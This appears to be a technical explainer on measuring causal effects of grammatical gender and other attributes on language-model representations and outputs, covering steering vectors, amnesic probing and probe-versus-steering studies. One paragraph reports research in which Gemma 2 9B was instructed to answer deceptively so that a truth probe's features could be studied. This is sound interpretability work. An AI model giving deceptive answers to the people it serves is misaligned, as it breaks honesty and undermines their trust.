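Small classes exaggerate the improvement. Classes had 28.6 nouns on average, but some had only five. With a total variance of about 8, sampling error adds about 0.3 to the squared length for a class of average size and 1.6 for a class of five. Each class average also included the noun it was predicting, so in a class of five, a fifth of the predicted difference came from that noun itself. Leaving each noun out of its class average would give a fairer comparison.

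Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues suggest that the classes differ because plural objects appear in different arrangements, with cars lined up in car parks and oranges piled in boxes. If so, much of the spread comes from the sentences in which people use singulars and plurals. Counterfactual pairs keep the rest of the sentence the same, so the differences between classes may be smaller there.

The groups can also be grammatical. In *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics*, Orzechowska and Baayen (2026) could predict a Polish word's gender, number and case, which marks its role in the sentence, from its vector. If the change from singular to plural differs between cases, a separate average for each case would show it. For Spanish, natural groups include nouns that change only their last letter, nouns that add a letter, and pairs of different words such as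 *padre* and *madre*.

### When an average hides opposite effects

Work on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour, shows the practical effects of a poor average. Researchers often make a steering vector by averaging the differences between paired examples, as the paired estimator does. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) made steering vectors for 36 kinds of behaviour in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they averaged the differences between the vectors for answers that matched it and answers that did not.

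Adding the average made the desired answers more likely overall, but less likely for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Adding the average worked more reliably for behaviours whose individual differences had a high cosine similarity with their average.

Braun and colleagues had measured the averages precisely. With 200 to 500 training examples, a new sample produced almost the same vector (cosine above 0.99), so imprecision did not cause the failures. But some of the averages summarized differences that pointed in many directions. A later thesis, Braun (2026), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes the failures to behaviours that a single added vector is too simple to capture. Low agreement among the differences could also arise if a dataset mixes several behaviours, each with its own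 clear direction.

Grammatical gender is much narrower than a behaviour such as honesty, and the edits are more uniform, so a third is probably too pessimistic an estimate for gender. The same check is easy to run with the individual effects.

### What to report with the average

The first figure to report with ψ is the variance of Δ, which is the mean squared length of Δ minus the corrected squared length of ψ. It is also useful to split the variance into the part between lemmas and the part between sentences with the same lemma. This split needs the half-sample correction too, because the averages for lemmas with few sentences contain a lot of sampling error, which makes lemmas look more different than they are.

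The second is a list of averages by lemma, with the number of sentences for each. Readers can use it to find the nouns that ψ describes badly and look for a pattern, such as opposite effects for jobs that people associate with men and with women. With hundreds of lemmas, a plot of each average's length against its cosine with ψ is easier to read than a table.

The third measure is the share of individual effects that point along ψ, meaning those with a positive dot product with it. This share can be high even when ψ accounts for little of the squared length. In the earlier example, each edit moved a vector 10 units, but only 3 of those units were in a shared direction, so the average accounts for 9% of the squared length. If the movement in that direction varies between edits with a standard deviation of 1, practically every effect still points along ψ. Such an average gives the correct sign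 of the change in that direction for almost every noun, but it is a poor substitute for the whole change.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) is a good example of this kind of report. It plots how far the difference between each pair of words extends along the average direction, next to the same measurement for random pairs. The random differences centre on zero, while most of the real ones are positive, and the two groups separate most clearly for simple contrasts such as male and female. For edited sentences, the harmless edits described in the previous section would be a stricter baseline than random words.

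A researcher should check the average against effects that were not used to compute it, because each effect pulls the average towards itself. This pull is strong in 768 dimensions. If gender had no average effect, and the numbers in Δ varied independently with equal variance, about 79% of the 1,232 gender effects from AnCora would still have a positive dot product with their own average. With only 50 pairs, nearly all of them would. Computing ψ from half of the lemmas and checking it against the effects for the other half brings the expected share back to 50% when there is no average effect.

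## What the effect shows about whether the model uses the attribute

ψ measures how much a noun's vector changes with its gender. It does not show whether the model uses gender, meaning that its output depends on gender through that vector. A large change in the vector may not affect the output, and a model may use gender even when ψ is zero.

### Why ψ does not settle the question

Even an untrained network produces an effect. Before training, its stored vectors are random numbers, so *programador* and *programadora* have different vectors and Δ is not zero. The random differences between the two forms of each noun point in unrelated directions and would mostly cancel when averaged over many lemmas. But the difference between the articles doesn't cancel, because the same two articles appear with every noun. Suppose the random vectors are (0.6, −0.2) for *el* and (−0.4, 0.4) for *la*, and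 the untrained network adds half of the article's vector to the noun's. The article then contributes 0.5 × (1.0, −0.6) = (0.5, −0.3) to Δ for every noun. With enough nouns, the untrained network's ψ will be close to (0.5, −0.3).

A non-zero ψ is weak evidence of learning. A better test would run the same sentence pairs through a trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture, then compare how consistent the effects are. Amini and colleagues did not report ψ for the untrained networks they used as a baseline.

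Training can also leave an effect on the representation that doesn't change the output. In the example of nurses and programmers, ψ was (1.5, 0). Suppose the model computes a score as a weighted sum of the vector's two numbers, with weights (0, 1). The male programmer's vector, (1, 3), and the female programmer's, (0, 3), both give a score of 3. For a weighted sum, the average change in the score is the dot product of the weights and ψ, which here is 0 × 1.5 + 1 × 0 = 0. With weights (1, 1), it would be 1.5.

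A real model scores tens of thousands of words, so moving a last-layer vector in almost any direction changes at least one score. But the position of the measured vector still matters. In BERT, the last-layer vector of a visible noun influences only the prediction at that noun's own position, so even a large ψ there has no effect on how BERT fills in a masked adjective two words away.

A missing effect does not rule out use either. The average can be zero because opposite individual effects cancel out, as the previous section explained, or the model may encode the attribute somewhere other than the measured vector. Suppose that at some layer gender changes the article's vector by (1, 0) and the noun's vector not at all, and that the model predicts a masked adjective from the article. Someone who measures only the noun's vector will find no effect, even though the prediction depends on gender.

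### Three effects

These examples involve different causal effects, and each requires its own experiment.

| Effect | What the researcher changes | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute on representation | The sentence | A vector |
| Attribute on output | The sentence | The model's prediction |
| Representation on output | A vector, with the sentence unchanged | The model's prediction |

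ψ is the average effect of the attribute on the representation. To show use, a researcher must also show that the output responds to the part of the vector that the attribute changes.

Suppose a model computes the score of a masked adjective as 3 times a number in the article's vector plus 1 times a number in the noun's vector. Both numbers are +1 for the masculine and −1 for the feminine. Switching the gender changes each number by 2, so the score changes by 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. If the researcher keeps the masculine sentence but replaces the noun's vector with its feminine counterpart, the score changes by 2. A quarter of gender's effect on the output therefore passes through the noun's vector.

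If the article's weight is −1 instead of 3, gender's effect on the score becomes −2 + 2 = 0, but the score still depends on both vectors. So even an unchanged output does not show that the model makes no use of gender.

The output can show whether the model uses the attribute when the vector is the only route to the output. BERT predicts a masked word from only the last-layer vector at the mask, so any effect of gender on that prediction must pass through that vector.

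### From the attribute to the output

Amini and colleagues used this setting to study 30 Spanish adjectives, including the words for "beautiful", "strong", "rich" and "emotional". They chose sentences where the focus noun had exactly one adjective, masked the adjective, and ran the masculine and feminine versions through XLM-RoBERTa. For each of the 30 adjectives, they calculated the effect on its log probability, as described earlier, and took the median over the sentences. The median was negative, meaning feminine, for *hermoso* (beautiful) and positive for *racional* (rational).

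They used the median because the predictions were noisy. If the effects for an adjective in five sentences were −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 6, the mean would be 1, which suggests a strong masculine association. The median, −0.2, describes the typical sentence better. But it ignores how large the effect was in the sentence where gender mattered most, and it is not an average treatment effect.

The experiment shows that the model's choice of adjective depends on gender, and that the vector at the mask carries this dependence. It does not show how much of this effect came through the noun's vector, because the article and the noun were both visible to the model and both changed.

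#### The causal concept effect

Researchers who study classifiers often skip the representation and measure the effect on the output directly. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined this effect for image classifiers. With f for the classifier's output and C for a concept that is present (1) or absent (0) in an image, it is:

causal concept effect = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

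This is the average treatment effect with the output as the outcome. Goyal and colleagues tested it on images that each showed one coloured bar. The classifier had to decide whether the bar was horizontal or vertical, and the concept was the bar's colour. In one dataset, colour and orientation were unrelated. In the other, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green.

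The effect, calculated by switching the colour of each test image and comparing the two outputs, was zero for both datasets, so even the classifier trained on the biased images did not use colour. TCAV, a correlation-based method, gave colour a score of 0 on the balanced dataset but 1.0, the maximum, on the biased one.

The bars are also a practical example of the score with weights 0 and 1. Red and green bars have different pixels, so colour changes the network's input, but it doesn't change the output.

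Photographs are harder to edit than text. To show how a classifier for doctors depends on gender, a researcher would need the same picture with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce such pairs, but warned that it could learn the correlations they wanted to avoid and, for example, add cars to pictures of bicycles.

#### Comparing outputs with and without a concept

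Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) thought realistic counterfactual texts were too difficult to generate for most concepts. The main example in their paper, *CausaLM*, is a classifier that predicts the sentiment of political news. Its predictions may depend on an article's adjectives or on the politician being discussed, and these are correlated because writers choose harsher adjectives for politicians they dislike.

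They therefore changed the representation instead of the text. They trained a copy of BERT further so that its vectors would no longer reveal the concept, such as adjectives, but would still reveal a control concept, such as the politician. They defined the effect as the difference between the average output with the ordinary vectors and with the altered ones.

This differs from the effect of an edit in two ways. It compares a concept's presence with its absence, whereas a Spanish noun like *programador* has to be either masculine or feminine. It also compares two networks, so part of the difference may come from the extra training.

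Feder and colleagues measure the change in the output by adding up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If the probabilities go from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The formula averages over texts before it takes absolute values, so opposite changes in different texts still cancel.

#### Individual, average and absolute effects

By paying people to write the counterfactuals, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, were able to measure effects that other methods only estimate. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to change one aspect of each, such as the quality of the food, and leave everything else alone. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. They distinguish three quantities:

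- The individual effect is the difference between a classifier's outputs for two versions of one review.
- The average effect is the mean of the individual effects for one kind of change, such as from bad food to good food.
- The absolute effect is the mean size of the average effects for every pair of values, without their signs.

In a BERT model that predicted ratings of one to five stars, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average. Changing it from bad to unmentioned raised the rating by 1.00, and changing it from good to unmentioned lowered it by 0.82. The absolute effect of food is the average size of these three changes, (1.90 + 1.00 + 0.82) ÷ 3 = 1.24 stars. Like the measure in *CausaLM*, the absolute effect can be zero when the individual effects are large but opposite.

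Human raters had also scored the edited reviews, which allows a comparison with BERT. Better food raised the human ratings by 1.84 stars, almost the same as for BERT. Better service raised them by only 0.98 stars, compared with 1.42 for BERT, so BERT relied on service more than the raters did.

Abraham and colleagues then tested how well several explanation methods predicted the individual effects. Most, including CausaLM, did worse than a simple baseline that used a different real review with the desired combination of aspects as the counterfactual. An estimate made by altering representations can therefore poorly predict the effect of editing the text.

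### The average output and the output at the average

If an output score is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, adding ψ to a typical vector changes the score by the average effect. This doesn't generally work for probabilities, because they are not weighted sums.

Suppose a model turns a score s into a probability with the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). Two sentences have scores of 0 and 4 when the noun is feminine, and making the noun masculine adds 2 to each score. The individual effects on the score are both 2, so the average effect equals each of them.

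| | Feminine score | Masculine score | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0 | 2 | 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38 |
| Sentence B | 4 | 6 | 0.998 − 0.982 = 0.02 |
| Average score | 2 | 4 | 0.98 − 0.88 = 0.10 |

The average change in probability is 0.20, twice the change at the average score. The two differ because the same change in score alters the probability a lot when it is near 0.5 and hardly at all when it is near 0 or 1.

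The average effect on the score can even be zero when the average effect on the probability is not. If gender raises the score from 0 to 2 in sentence A and lowers it from 4 to 2 in sentence B, the probability changes by +0.38 and −0.10, an average of +0.14. To measure the average effect on the output, a researcher should therefore calculate the output for both versions of every sentence and average the differences.

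### Changing the vector directly

To measure the effect of a representation on the output, the researcher changes the vector partway through the computation and lets the model continue. Take the male programmer's vector, (1, 3), and a direction u = (1, 0) that carries gender. There are three common edits:

- **Erasing** removes the part of the vector along u, which gives (0, 3).
- **Adding** moves the vector a chosen distance along u. Subtracting ψ gives (−0.5, 3).
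- **Swapping** replaces the part along u with the corresponding part of another noun's vector. With the female nurse's vector, (0, 0), the result is (0, 3).

Erasing produces exactly the female programmer's vector here instead of the intended vector without gender, so zero is not neutral in this model. Some methods avoid this by setting the part along u to its average over the corpus, which is 0.6 in the ten example sentences. Swapping uses values that occur in the data, but they may not suit the noun. For example, giving the female programmer's vector the male nurse's value produces (2, 3) instead of the male programmer's (1, 3).

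#### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, the best-known early study of erasure, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical information that probes can find in its vectors. For each property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this on what remained until a new classifier could do no better than guess the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

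The table gives their results for visible words, for which BERT was originally right 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
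| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase from BERT's representations with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the information in an earlier layer. Broad parts of speech were only slightly easier for a probe to identify, but erasing them lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words by 32 points, compared with about 4 for erasing random directions.

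The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall in accuracy from 94% to 7% suggests. Removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly everything in the representation, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. When the words were masked, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of removal.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction. Six properties are too few to establish this in general, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a probe can detect a property at a layer where that property doesn't matter for word prediction.

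#### Steering by number and gender

Guerner and colleagues made a much smaller edit. They found a single direction for an attribute and replaced only the vector's component along it, using values from contexts with the opposite attribute. After "The kids", for example, they tried to make the model prefer *walks* to *walk*.

The swap worked for the grammatical number of English verbs in both GPT-2 and Llama 2. The models chose the form the researchers wanted almost as often as they had chosen the correct form before the swap. The swap failed for the gender of French adjectives in a French version of GPT-2.

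The failure doesn't show that the French model makes no use of gender. The gender direction alone held only 34% of the model's information about gender, compared with 52% and 55% for number in the English models, so the swap may have missed most of what the model used. Guerner and colleagues blame the failure on the French model's smaller size and smaller training set, and they note that small English models also did worse on number. This experiment can't show whether gender is harder to steer than number, because the attribute, the language and the model all changed together.

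#### Does the edit change only the attribute?

Amini and colleagues object that we often can't be sure an edit to a vector changes only the intended property. If the direction for gender also carries some information about profession, erasing that direction will change predictions about both. They edited sentences instead for this reason.

Erasing random directions shows how much damage an edit of the same size does by itself, which answers part of the objection. It can't rule out that the erased direction also carries a second, correlated property. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct label for the erased property and retrained its final step. For broad parts of speech, word accuracy recovered from 62% to 97%, which suggests that the label could make up for what the edit had removed. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 74%, so the edit had removed other information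 too. The retraining inflates these recoveries, because adding labels to unedited vectors also raised accuracy by 3 or 4 points.

Guerner and colleagues measured the side effects of erasing the number direction in GPT-2. The vector kept practically all of its other information about the next word. But 13% of that other information could also be found in the number direction, so the direction contained information about more than number.

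A stricter check compares the edited vector's output with the output for a real counterfactual text. Guerner and colleagues did this with the restaurant reviews from *CEBaB*. For the five-star BERT classifier, swapping instead of erasing reduced the error in the predicted direction of change from 0.77 to 0.58, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no agreement. For GPT-2, the error was 0.99 even with swapping, so editing the vector was almost useless as a substitute for editing the text.

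With paired sentences, a researcher can instead replace the noun's entire vector with the one from the other version of the sentence and leave the other words' vectors unchanged. This requires no gender direction, and the new vector is one the model computes. But the swap also carries over everything else the edit changed, including the noun's spelling. A null result would not rule out that the model uses gender, because later layers could recover the original gender from the article.

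### Recent evidence on reading and steering

Studies from 2026 have compared what a classifier can read from modern models with what changes their output. These studies examine facts, truth and answers to simple tasks instead of gender or number.

#### Categories and their members

A language model that completes "Tokyo is part of" with "Japan" must have some information about which country Tokyo belongs to. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) found a direction for each category, such as Japan. To test reading, they checked whether the direction that best matched an item's vector belonged to the right category. To test steering, they subtracted the direction for the right category, added the direction for a wrong one, and checked whether the model then assigned the wrong one a higher probability. The table shows the share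 of successes for the smallest and largest of their four models.

| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: reading | Llama 3.2 3B: steering | Qwen3 14B: reading | Qwen3 14B: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

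Reading and steering are different tasks, so a lower number for steering means little by itself. Comparing models is more informative. For organisms, the directions were nearly as easy to read in Qwen3 14B as in the Llama model, but steering succeeded less than a fifth as often. Qwen3 14B clearly had the information, since Sakata and colleagues had kept only questions that the models answered correctly, but it did not depend much on these particular directions.

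In Llama 3.1 8B, random directions of the same length succeeded 0.14% of the time, compared with 56% for the directions that Sakata and colleagues found. Directions based on the average vector of each category's members, the closest thing in the study to an unpaired difference, succeeded 16% of the time.

#### The features behind a truth probe

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They told the model Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively, gave it factual statements, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's vectors into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each.

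Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 in the probe's top 100 did not rank as high for the answer. Removing 16 features from both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. Removing the probe-only features affected the probe's reading more than the model's answers.

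The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so removing them was likely to change more answers. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 9%. Removing the probe-only features still had more effect than removing random ones, so the model made at least some use of them. Taking account of how active each feature was produced a better list, and removing the features on it changed 18% of the answers.

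#### Reading comes first in training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) makes the comparison at eight points in the training of six Pythia models, which have 160 million to 12 billion parameters. After 1,000 of 143,000 steps, a probe could already separate the two possible answers to simple tasks almost perfectly in every model. The models' own answers improved much later. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the largest model's answers rose from 0.52 to 0.91, and passed 0.9 only at the end of training.

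Xun then added the probe's direction to the vectors and compared the result with adding random directions of the same length. There was no clear difference in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. The probe's direction made the answers worse in four combinations from early in training and better in one. About two of 48 tests would look unusual by chance, so the one improvement is not good evidence that adding the direction helps.

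Early in training, these failures are easy to explain because a model that cannot do the task has no correct procedure to steer. By the end, however, the largest model answered well but still did not respond to the probe's direction. The probe must have found information about the answer other than what the model used. The pushes may also have been too weak, because the vectors' natural variation along the probe's direction grew by up to 57 times. Xun replies that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, and treats the result as evidence against this one direction, not as proof that steering is impossible.

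### What each claim requires

These studies test whether readable information influences the output, but they do not test ψ, the direction in which an edit moves the vector, rather than the direction that best separates two classes. The closest test of ψ is Amini and colleagues' substitution experiment, described in the previous section. It altered the vector at a masked word, so it is evidence that the model uses ψ there. No one appears to have run the same test on the vector of a visible noun and recorded the predictions for other words.

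| Claim | Measurement it needs |
|---|---|
| A noun's vector depends on gender | Δ for correctly edited pairs, or ψ with its sampling error |
| The model learned this dependence | The same measurement in an untrained network with the same architecture |
| A classifier can read gender from the vector | Probe accuracy on new nouns, with both versions of every sentence |
| The model's predictions depend on gender | The difference in output between the two versions, sentence by sentence |
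| They depend on gender through the noun's vector | The change in output when only that vector comes from the other version |
| They depend on the direction of ψ | The change in output after an edit along ψ, compared with random directions of the same length and with the real counterfactual |
| The model makes no use of gender for a given output | Individual changes in output close to zero, and no response to swapped vectors at any layer or word that carries gender |
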